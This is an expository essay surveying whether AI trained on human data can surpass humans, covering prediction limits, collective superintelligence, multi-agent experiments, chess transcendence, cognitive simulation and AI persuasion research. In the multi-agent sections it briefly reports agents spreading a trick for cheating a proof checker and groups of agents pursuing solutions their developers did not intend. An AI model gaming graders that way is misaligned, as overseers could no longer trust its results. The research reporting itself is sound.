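A perfect predictor of the internet would be superhuman, but nobody can train one, and some of its skills are probably out of reach for any practical system. Finzi and colleagues point out that a short key fully determines the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, yet the output looks like pure noise to any observer who lacks the key and has realistic computing power. Hashes and the factors of huge numbers are effectively noise to such an observer too. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't predict the factors when the primes are large.

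E, the Chinchilla formula's estimate of an ideal predictor's loss, may also be too high. If none of the models used to fit the formula has begun to learn a difficult skill, lacking it will add about the same loss to each of them, and the fitted value of E will include that loss. A model whose loss is close to the estimated E could therefore still have superhuman skills left to learn.

Even when a skill is learnable, training may give a model very little reason to learn it. Suppose that one token in a million requires a superhuman skill, and that a model without the skill loses 10 nats on each such token, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If the model masters the skill completely, its average loss falls by

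10 nats × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats per token

That reduction in loss is about 2,000 times smaller than the gap between reading English forwards and backwards. Adding 0.04% more training text would reduce Chinchilla's loss by the same amount, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. Nobody looking at a loss curve would notice whether the model had acquired the skill.

The model might still acquire it. Training adjusts the parameters in response to individual examples, and a badly wrong prediction produces a strong correction even when examples of that kind are rare. In a training run of 30 trillion tokens, one token in a million is 30 million examples, and language models learn many facts that appear far less often.

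A model has a limited number of parameters and limited computation for each token, so capacity used for one skill is unavailable for others. An ability that saves 0.1 nats on one token in a thousand lowers the average loss ten times as much as the superhuman skill in the example. If it also takes less capacity, training will favor it. The scaling view is therefore most plausible for superhuman abilities that grow out of generally useful ones. Getting better at following long arguments helps a model predict textbooks, contracts and detective novels, and might eventually make it a better reader than any human. Factoring 600-digit numbers is a less plausible case because it helps predict almost no other text on the internet.

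### Whether text reveals the thoughts behind it

Yudkowsky writes that the model must capture "the thoughts in your mind whose shadow is your text output". But many different thoughts can produce the same words. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on how well any system can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. They write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, and split the uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning into two parts:

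H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is ambiguity that the context would resolve. If p is the best achievable chance of recovering the exact meaning from the words, and there are |M| possible meanings, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1)

Here H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. If an utterance leaves four meanings equally likely, p can be no higher than 25%. More training data can't raise this limit, because it depends only on how people use the language.

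Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so viewers who see a line like "have chewing gum?" must work out from the scene who is meant. The theoretical ceiling on accuracy in identifying the pronoun was about 93%. None of the six models they tested exceeded it, and the models did little better than a simple rule that was right 85% of the time. The rule was to use the pronoun in the line if there was one and otherwise to answer "I".

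A person who had only those single lines would face the same limit. The context in the formula includes earlier conversation as well as the physical scene, and a language model often has pages of earlier text. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future work. They tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, though a larger one could only have come closer to the ceiling, not passed it.

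More importantly, the predictor argument does not require a model to recover every thought, because thoughts that don't affect what someone writes have no effect on the loss. The theorem does count against a literal reading of Sutskever's claim that people's thoughts and feelings "could be deduced from next-token prediction", but not against the chess example, where the record of the game shows the position and the position largely determines Stockfish's move. The theorem is best read as a precise version of the limit of the record, since it measures how much of a speaker's meaning is missing from the words.

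### Getting superhuman ability out of a predictor

A model might predict beyond human level and still write like an ordinary person. If it is continuing a beginner's chess game, the most accurate prediction is a beginner's move, however well the model could play. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* uses related reasoning to argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would be unlikely to take control of humanity, because no human has ever done so.

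In the 2023 interview, Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he thought a good enough model could extrapolate from ordinary people to an imaginary person with far greater mental ability, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". When Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

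This case is weaker than the Stockfish example. The internet contains real Stockfish games, so training corrects the model when it predicts a weak move in a game labelled as Stockfish's. But no one far more intelligent than anyone who has lived has written anything on the internet, so training never corrects the model's predictions of what such a person would write. The model could just as well produce a novelist's idea of how a genius sounds.

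A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a prompt announcing a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. If every page in the training data that begins this way contains a mistaken proof, a perfect predictor may well produce another mistaken proof.

Prompts work better when ordinary text already records something beyond human ability. If a model could predict experimental results, a chemist would only have to describe an experiment that nobody has run and ask for the results section. The model wouldn't need to imitate a genius, because a typical results section reports what the chemicals did. Developers can also use reinforcement learning (RL) to reward correct answers instead of likely ones. Researchers disagree about whether RL mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has already produced or creates new ones, but that is a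 separate dispute with its own experiments.

### A ceiling by definition and a ceiling in practice

The predictor argument refutes the claim that a model cannot exceed people simply because people wrote its training data. The list of primes is enough to show this without an experiment. Anyone who expects a ceiling has to name another cause, such as missing information, too little computation or a training method that leaves the model relying on shortcuts.

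The argument does not rule out any of these causes, and careful supporters don't claim that it does. The 2026 newsletter post concludes only that there is "no clear ceiling" on how capable such models could get. Sutskever has also changed his emphasis. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. He and Patel discussed why people generalize better than models do. He could believe without contradiction that prediction has no human ceiling in principle and that enlarging current models is a poor way to approach perfect prediction.

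A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called the question "academic in 2024", because developers no longer relied on predicting human text alone. The question still matters for how much pretraining can contribute, and in particular for the abstraction barrier. In the earlier example of a physics library that ends just before Einstein's 1905 paper, relativity would help a model predict a few passages, such as the reported results of experiments on the Earth's motion through the ether. Training would therefore reward the discovery slightly, but a model could lower its loss much more by learning how physicists of the period phrased their sentences.

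## The case that human-level systems would be enough for superintelligence

If training on human data keeps every AI system near the level of a capable person, a developer could still make a million copies of one, run each faster than a person thinks, and have them work together. Some researchers argue that this collective would be superintelligent even if no single copy was, so a limit on individual systems would matter much less than it seems.

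### Speed and numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of this argument before large language models existed. In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he pointed out that artificial minds are easy to copy, and that each copy can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated, whereas a physicist's children have to learn physics from the beginning.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence can do what a person does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and according to the forum entry *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance must vastly exceed that of any current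 cognitive system across many general domains. Only quality superintelligence needs individual minds that are better than human ones.

More speed is usually more useful than more minds. Someone who thinks and reads ten times faster can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once may be only slightly quicker than one. A fast mind can also do a team's work by doing each part in turn, without needing meetings. The guide gives one possible exception, which is that people in a group often bring different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try several approaches.

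Companies already do things that no employee could do alone. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls them superintelligent only in a limited sense, because Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than current human groups. Companies also react slowly. A chain with 100,000 employees can't stop a shoplifter any faster than the one employee standing nearby.

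### Outperforming an organization

Genewein and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the argument. Their standard for superintelligence is to beat tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. They set it this high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, and they allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. They limit the human experts to 2010 technology so that the experts can't build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

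A human organization takes years to train new specialists, and its members learn what their colleagues know mainly by talking and reading. An AI collective could train one instance in a specialty, copy it along with its memory, and pause the copies when it no longer needed them. Instances with the same design could also share the adjustments that training makes to their parameters, so that each learned from the others' experience. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

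They then imagine millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first ones did. They write that it "seems hard to argue" that this would not be superintelligence. But they leave open which tasks such groups could do better than their individual members, and this is the weakest point in the argument. For example, a research institute made up of a million copies of a good chemist may not be a million times as capable as one chemist.

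### How fast the AI population could grow

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same computation go about three times as far. Together these give

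1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. For every AI instance that developers can run today, they could then run more instances than there are people.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI systems people can run at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year. They multiply 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available for running models by a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. They base the efficiency figure largely on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by March 2025 a better model cost about $0.04.

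Prices can also fall because companies compete or hardware gets cheaper, and the growth in computing power already reflects cheaper hardware. Genewein and colleagues put the gain from better algorithms for running models at about threefold a year. Using threefold instead of tenfold would reduce the estimate from 25-fold to 7.5-fold, and the population would still double about every four months.

The tenfold and 25-fold rates are extrapolated from recent trends, and nobody has observed a growing population of human-level AI researchers. Growth could slow if chips, electricity or money ran short. More capable systems may also need more computation per copy, and developers will use some of their computers for training. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human research effort.

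Genewein and colleagues compare this growth with an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that sustaining this pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. At tenfold growth a year, an AI population would increase 18-fold in about 15 months. That rate includes the effect of rising spending. On a constant budget, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would give 4.5-fold growth a year, and the same increase would take nearly two years. The 18-fold increase in researchers only kept Moore's law on pace, so faster progress would require even more of them.

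People disagree about why each extra researcher achieves less. One commenter on the reading-group guide claimed, without posting the data, that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least 1,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organization, saying that scientists can't keep up with each other's papers. A graphene researcher replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, while a publishable experiment now requires stacking perfect sheets of material and wiring them with great precision. AI collectives might avoid the problem by sharing knowledge better if poor organization is the main cause, but they will face the same harder problems as people if the easy discoveries have already been made.

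MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects. They calculate that a century of technological progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, and they raise this to 10,000-fold to account for experiments and equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if the growth rates are far off, but it depends on AI research effort first matching human research effort.

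### Work that cannot be hurried

A million copies of a human-level system, each working at ten times human speed, would do ten million researcher-years of work every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are about ten million working human researchers, so the copies would roughly double the world's research effort.

How much sooner would a particular project finish? Imagine one that would take a single researcher ten years, including one year of waiting in the laboratory for cells to grow. If w is the share of the project that nobody can shorten and k is how much faster the rest goes, then

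speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Here w is 0.1. One copy at ten times human speed would do the nine years of other work in 0.9 years, and the project would take 1.9 years, about 5.3 times faster. If a million such copies could divide the work perfectly, they would finish it in 28 seconds, but the cells would still need a year, so adding copies can never make the project more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

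The collective could still run thousands of projects at once if it had enough laboratories, so its total output could grow much more than tenfold. But Genewein and colleagues also expect a superintelligence to finish a project in perhaps a tenth of the time human experts need. If unavoidable waiting takes up more than 10% of the human experts' time on a project, the collective would miss that target, however many copies worked on it.

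MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much more thinking can reduce the time spent waiting. AI researchers could reanalyze old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and plan the rest much more carefully. If better planning made half of the laboratory work in the example unnecessary, the maximum speedup would rise from ten times to twenty. But these methods do little to shorten a trial that measures whether patients survive five years after treatment.

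They also argue that average progress could be very fast even if medicine made no progress, because mathematics and computer science need few slow experiments. This is a good reply to doubts that AI could greatly accelerate technology, but a weaker defense of the claim that the collective would be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform human organizations on virtually all tasks, and medicine is a large part of what people care about.

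### What happens when developers add agents

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested much smaller groups, made up of AI agents (language models that act in steps and use tools). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four across 260 combinations of model, task and form of teamwork. In some teams the agents worked alone and a final step combined their answers. In others they debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Each team was allowed the same total number of reasoning rounds as a single agent, so it couldn't do better just by doing more work.

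The last two columns of the table give the change in success rate compared with a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
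| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all tasks and types of team was −0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third examined its operations. Building a wall in the video game Minecraft required only looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work.

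Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the agent alone already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This matters less for superintelligence, where the important problems are ones that no single system can solve. It matters more that Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total amount of thinking, whereas the argument for collective superintelligence assumes that the total will grow enormously. Their results therefore show that some tasks go worse when divided among agents, but don't rule out that a larger total would help.

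*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams built from a single model, which is closer to a collective of copies. Performance improved as agents were added, but then declined. On problems in logic and abstract algebra, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, was about 27% lower with eight agents than with one. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents. If every agent reads messages from every other, eight agents have 56 one-way connections and a million have about a trillion, so a very large collective would have to restrict which agents communicate. If they all reported to one chief executive instead, they would need only a million connections, but the chief executive would have to read a million reports.

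Adding agents can increase total output even as each one becomes less efficient. When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 agents to 20, most models completed more tasks in total. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's fell from 95.4% to 46.8%, because agents struggled to handle requests and submit finished work on time. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of up to 100 agents and found that its models largely failed to coordinate in groups of 50 or more, though it ran each configuration only once.

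Better organization may raise these limits. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), whose title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later, reports that structured coordination can reduce the overhead of enlarging a group. Agents also sometimes organize themselves. Genewein and colleagues describe recent incidents in which groups of agents had goals, an automatic grader and a great deal of computation. When standard approaches failed, the agents often began to coordinate and look for other solutions, including ones their developers had not intended. These incidents suggest that agents can coordinate without a plan from their developers, but they don't show how much a group gains as it grows.

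### Copies with the same blind spots

A million copies of one system may all make the same mistake. If the system misunderstands a chemical reaction, asking another copy to check probably won't help, because combining answers removes only the errors that the copies don't share. Genewein and colleagues think human groups owe much of their intelligence to differences between specialists, and they leave open whether copies with different instructions can benefit in the same way. They say that specialization in current AI groups is often superficial, and that the gains often come from doing more work at once.

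Developers could make the copies less alike by training them on different material, or could combine them with models from other companies. Agents in a group already don't always behave alike. In the simulated mathematics conference described earlier, where a trick for cheating the proof checker spread quickly, some agents warned their peers, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran it thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it. Such differences should help most with mistakes that some members can recognize, and less with a false belief that every member learned from the same human books.

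The abstraction barrier, if it exists, would be a blind spot of this kind. A collective that could only recombine human concepts might do human science very quickly without adding a concept as basic as force. Genewein and colleagues reply that the collective might still reach superintelligence through its size and speed. This is plausible for most engineering and much of medicine, where people make progress mainly with existing concepts.

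This claim is less plausible for the rare problems that need a new basic concept. Human organizations sometimes form such concepts, so a collective that couldn't would do worse than them on those problems, even with a million times as many members. It could design better chips and batteries than any company but fail to discover relativity if it had only the physics library of 1905. Whether it would still count as superintelligent depends on how many exceptions "virtually all tasks" allows.

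## Whether a model can outperform the people it learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three chess models only on weak players' games, and two of them played much better than any of those players. They call this transcendence, which they define as achieving a higher average score than the best of the model's teachers. If imitation levels off at about the competence of the people imitated, as Silver and Sutton expect, all three models should have played like weak players.

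### Chess models that beat their teachers

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where a new account starts with a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on games by players rated below 1000, below 1300 and below 1500, respectively. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training data included neither the board nor the rules, and the only clue to who had played well was the result in each record.

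To get a rating, each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The models' playing strength depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a program chooses among a model's possible continuations. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each continuation with the probability the model assigns it. At lower temperatures it favors likely continuations more strongly, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely one.

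The models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but at a temperature of 1 they stayed within the range of the players they were trained on. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In the under-1000 model's games against Stockfish's lowest level, the low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably for a while and then leave a queen undefended. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is likely enough for the model to choose it at a low temperature.

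### How imitation becomes a vote

Suppose that in some position players choose the best move 40% of the time and spread their mistakes over six other moves, at 10% each. A model that has learned these habits perfectly will give the best move a probability of 40%. Lowering the temperature to τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

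p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Squaring takes the best move from 0.4 to 0.16 and each of the six mistakes from 0.1 to 0.01, so the model plays the best move 0.16/0.22 of the time, or 73%. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move almost every time, although no player in the group plays it even half the time.

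Now suppose 40% still choose the best move, but 55% make the same mistake and 5% make a different one. Lowering the temperature makes this model worse.

| Temperature | Best move, scattered mistakes | Best move, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 22% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues proved that without a lower temperature their models couldn't have beaten their best teacher, under certain assumptions. All the players face the same mix of positions, each contributes equally to the data, and the model fits that data perfectly. At a temperature of 1, the model then plays each move as often as the group does, so its average score is the average of the k players' scores:

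R(model) = [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] / k ≤ the highest R(f_i)

A model that reproduces the mix of moves made by a group of players can't outperform the best of them, because its expected performance is an average of theirs. At a sufficiently low sampling temperature, the model beats the best player if and only if always choosing the group's most common move would.

A model can outperform the people it learned from even when most of them don't know the right answer. For example, ten specialists might each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions and choose at random among 20 legal moves elsewhere. Each would be right 14.5% of the time. In any position, the one specialist who knows the best move makes 10% of the group's choices, and the other nine spread the remaining 90% evenly over the 20 moves, which gives each move 4.5%. The best move gets 14.5% in total and every other move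 gets 4.5%, so a model that picks the most common move is always right.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because a player rated 1500 isn't just a noisy version of one rated 2000, whereas a player rated 1000 does resemble one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes. In their data, players' choices in common positions varied less when the rating limit was higher, which fits this explanation. But they could measure the variation only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes much of the middle of the game.

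None of the three models got much above 1500, which may also be because a network this small can't play any better without seeing the board. Training the same network on much stronger players' games would help test this.

The experiment refutes the simplest version of the imitation argument, because a system trained only to imitate players outperformed all of them. But it did so by making fewer mistakes, and the best moves were already in the data. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

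A model that plays better can also be worse at predicting the players' moves. In the example with scattered mistakes, a perfect predictor of those moves has a loss of 1.75 nats per move. The version at a temperature of 0.5 plays the best move almost twice as often, but its loss as a predictor of the same players is 1.98 nats. A version that always played the best move would give no probability to the 60% of moves that were mistakes, so its loss would be infinite.

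### Combining what different people know

People often make the same mistakes. For example, many think the capital of Australia is Sydney. A model could still learn that it is Canberra, because people who know the answer write most of the text about Australian politics.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and distinguish it from the skill denoising that explains the chess result. Denoising cancels out errors that people make independently. Selection relies on people writing more about what they understand. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence requires

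E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a and r_b are how well experts a and b answer a question, g_a and g_b are their shares of the text on that question, and E is the average over all questions. So, on balance, the better expert on a question needs to have written more about it.

A lawyer and a doctor might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each would score 60%. If each wrote 90% of the text in their own field and 10% in the other's, a model that copied the text exactly would be right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time in both fields, so it would beat them both without any change in temperature. The earlier proof doesn't apply because the two experts no longer contribute equally to every subject.

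Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas with a large network of facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have learned before. They simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts, had them write short paragraphs, and trained language models on those paragraphs. In the denoising experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on paragraphs by 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert.

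In the selection experiment, each expert knew 10% of the facts (only 1% in some runs), grouped by subject. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. It was more accurate when the experts kept more strictly to the subjects they knew.

Skill generalization, Abreu and colleagues' term for combining facts that no single expert had put together, was much harder. For example, one expert might know who wrote a song and another might know where that songwriter was born, but neither knows both facts. Swanson made a real discovery of this kind when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome.

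The model for this experiment had a billion parameters and could recall almost all the single facts. After training on 80,000 examples that each combined facts known to one expert, it correctly answered 34% of questions that required combining facts from two experts. Guessing from which names often occurred together would have scored 20%. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the score only to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, in this case the songwriter's name, raised it to more than 60%, because each step was then a fact that some expert knew.

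These experiments used small models and invented facts, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. The mechanisms should carry over, and they help explain why a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky better than most people can discuss either.

Imitation will probably fail when experts and the public share the same mistake. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was a major cause. The public and the specialists largely agreed in 1970, so a model trained on medical writing from that year couldn't correct the error by following either the majority or the specialists. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", where nobody in the data has any part of the skill.

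### Chess programs built to play like people

Zhang and colleagues wanted their models to play well, whereas Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built the Maia chess models, introduced in 2020, to predict the moves that people make. Each of the nine models learned from Lichess players in a narrow band of ratings, and the bands ran from about 1100 to about 1900. A Maia model can predict about half the moves of players at its level, which is more than Stockfish can, even though Stockfish would easily beat any of the Maia models.

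Playing a game well and predicting how people play it are separate skills. Stockfish finds strong chess moves by calculating ahead, without using any information about the mistakes club players tend to make. Similarly, DeepMind found that AlphaGo Zero predicted professional Go players' moves less accurately than a network trained on human games, but it played much better.

Maia also shows that it is hard to imitate weak players by choosing their most likely moves. Its developers note that the models play above the ratings of the people they learned from, because a player's most common move is better than many of the moves that player makes. A convincing imitation of a beginner would have to blunder about as often as a beginner does, and in the same kinds of positions.

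### How accurately models predict people

Outside chess, research on how well language models predict people has centered on Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They gathered 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. They then trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model further to predict the choices. In one typical experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two slot machines and have to work out which pays better.

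Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back from training. Its average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur therefore gave participants' actual choices a typical probability of 64%, and Llama gave them 56%. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama when the researchers changed the story around a task, when they added a third slot machine, and when they tested logical reasoning, which was not in the training data.

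Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like that person from start to finish. Suppose a participant choosing between two slot machines plays one 55 times and then the other 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will get 98 of the 99 choices after the first right. But if the same rule is used to play the game, it will never switch machines, however badly the first one pays.

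Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur has a similar weakness. In one task with two machines, one paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds reversed after 50 turns. Centaur predicted another player's choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it stayed until the end with the machine that now paid out less often. The other player was a simple learning formula, not a person, so the result is better evidence about Centaur's behavior than about how closely it resembles people.

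In a slot-machine task that was part of Centaur's training, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Centaur also made far more errors than people did in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, where the rule changes without warning.

The original paper reported a better result for the slot-machine task. Centaur, playing by itself, averaged 54.1 points to people's 52.8 and explored to a similar degree. But the two papers used different measures, and a simulation can earn about as much as people do while making its choices in a different order or for different reasons.

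Other critics question whether Centaur understands the tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that the model may be exploiting patterns in the data. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a version of this criticism, published in January 2026, which says that Centaur learned statistical shortcuts instead of responding to what the questions meant. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism for human thought, so it could at best become a unified model of behavior. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that matching human behavior shows a model shares the processes that produce it.

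The objection about mechanisms matters a great deal to psychologists but much less for capability, because a system could predict people by methods no brain uses and still be useful. The shortcuts matter more for capability because they can fail as soon as the situation changes.

Even an imperfect simulation can be good enough for some research. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro designed experiments about choices between two options and ran them on 25 participants at a time, all simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people and found that they could generalize. These tests concerned how often a group chose each option, which averages out many differences between individuals.

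Individuals are harder to predict than groups. Binz and colleagues say that their data mostly leaves out individual differences such as age and personality, and that it comes largely from people in rich Western countries. In 2024, Joon Sung Park of Stanford University and his colleagues tried to supply the missing information by having an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The simulations matched people's answers to a long social survey about 69% of the time. The people themselves matched their earlier answers about 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people were at reproducing their own answers.

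A group centered at Columbia University got less encouraging results in 2025 from "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on their answers to hundreds of questions. Across 19 new studies, the twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but simulations given only basic demographic facts were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

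These two results are compatible. If almost everyone answers 4, 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, a model that always predicts 5 will rarely be far wrong, but its predictions will not correlate with people's answers because they don't distinguish more enthusiastic people from less enthusiastic ones. The twins predicted people's general responses fairly well but captured rather little of how individuals differed. The detailed personal information did improve the correlation.

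### Persuading people without knowing them well

A poor model of other people seems likely to be a serious handicap in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

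The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

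| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. In comparisons within each experiment, the AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

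The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages of about the debaters' length and wait as long before sending them. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these restrictions, the estimated difference in performance was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

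The AI seems to have won largely by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well, so making more claims seems to have helped whether or not they were true. But the limits changed message length and timing together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

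In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

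The study is strong evidence that an AI can beat expert humans at changing strangers' minds through text. It doesn't show that the AI would win face to face, or against someone the listener knows and trusts. The format also favored the AI in some ways, since the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared material or type while they waited for a reply.

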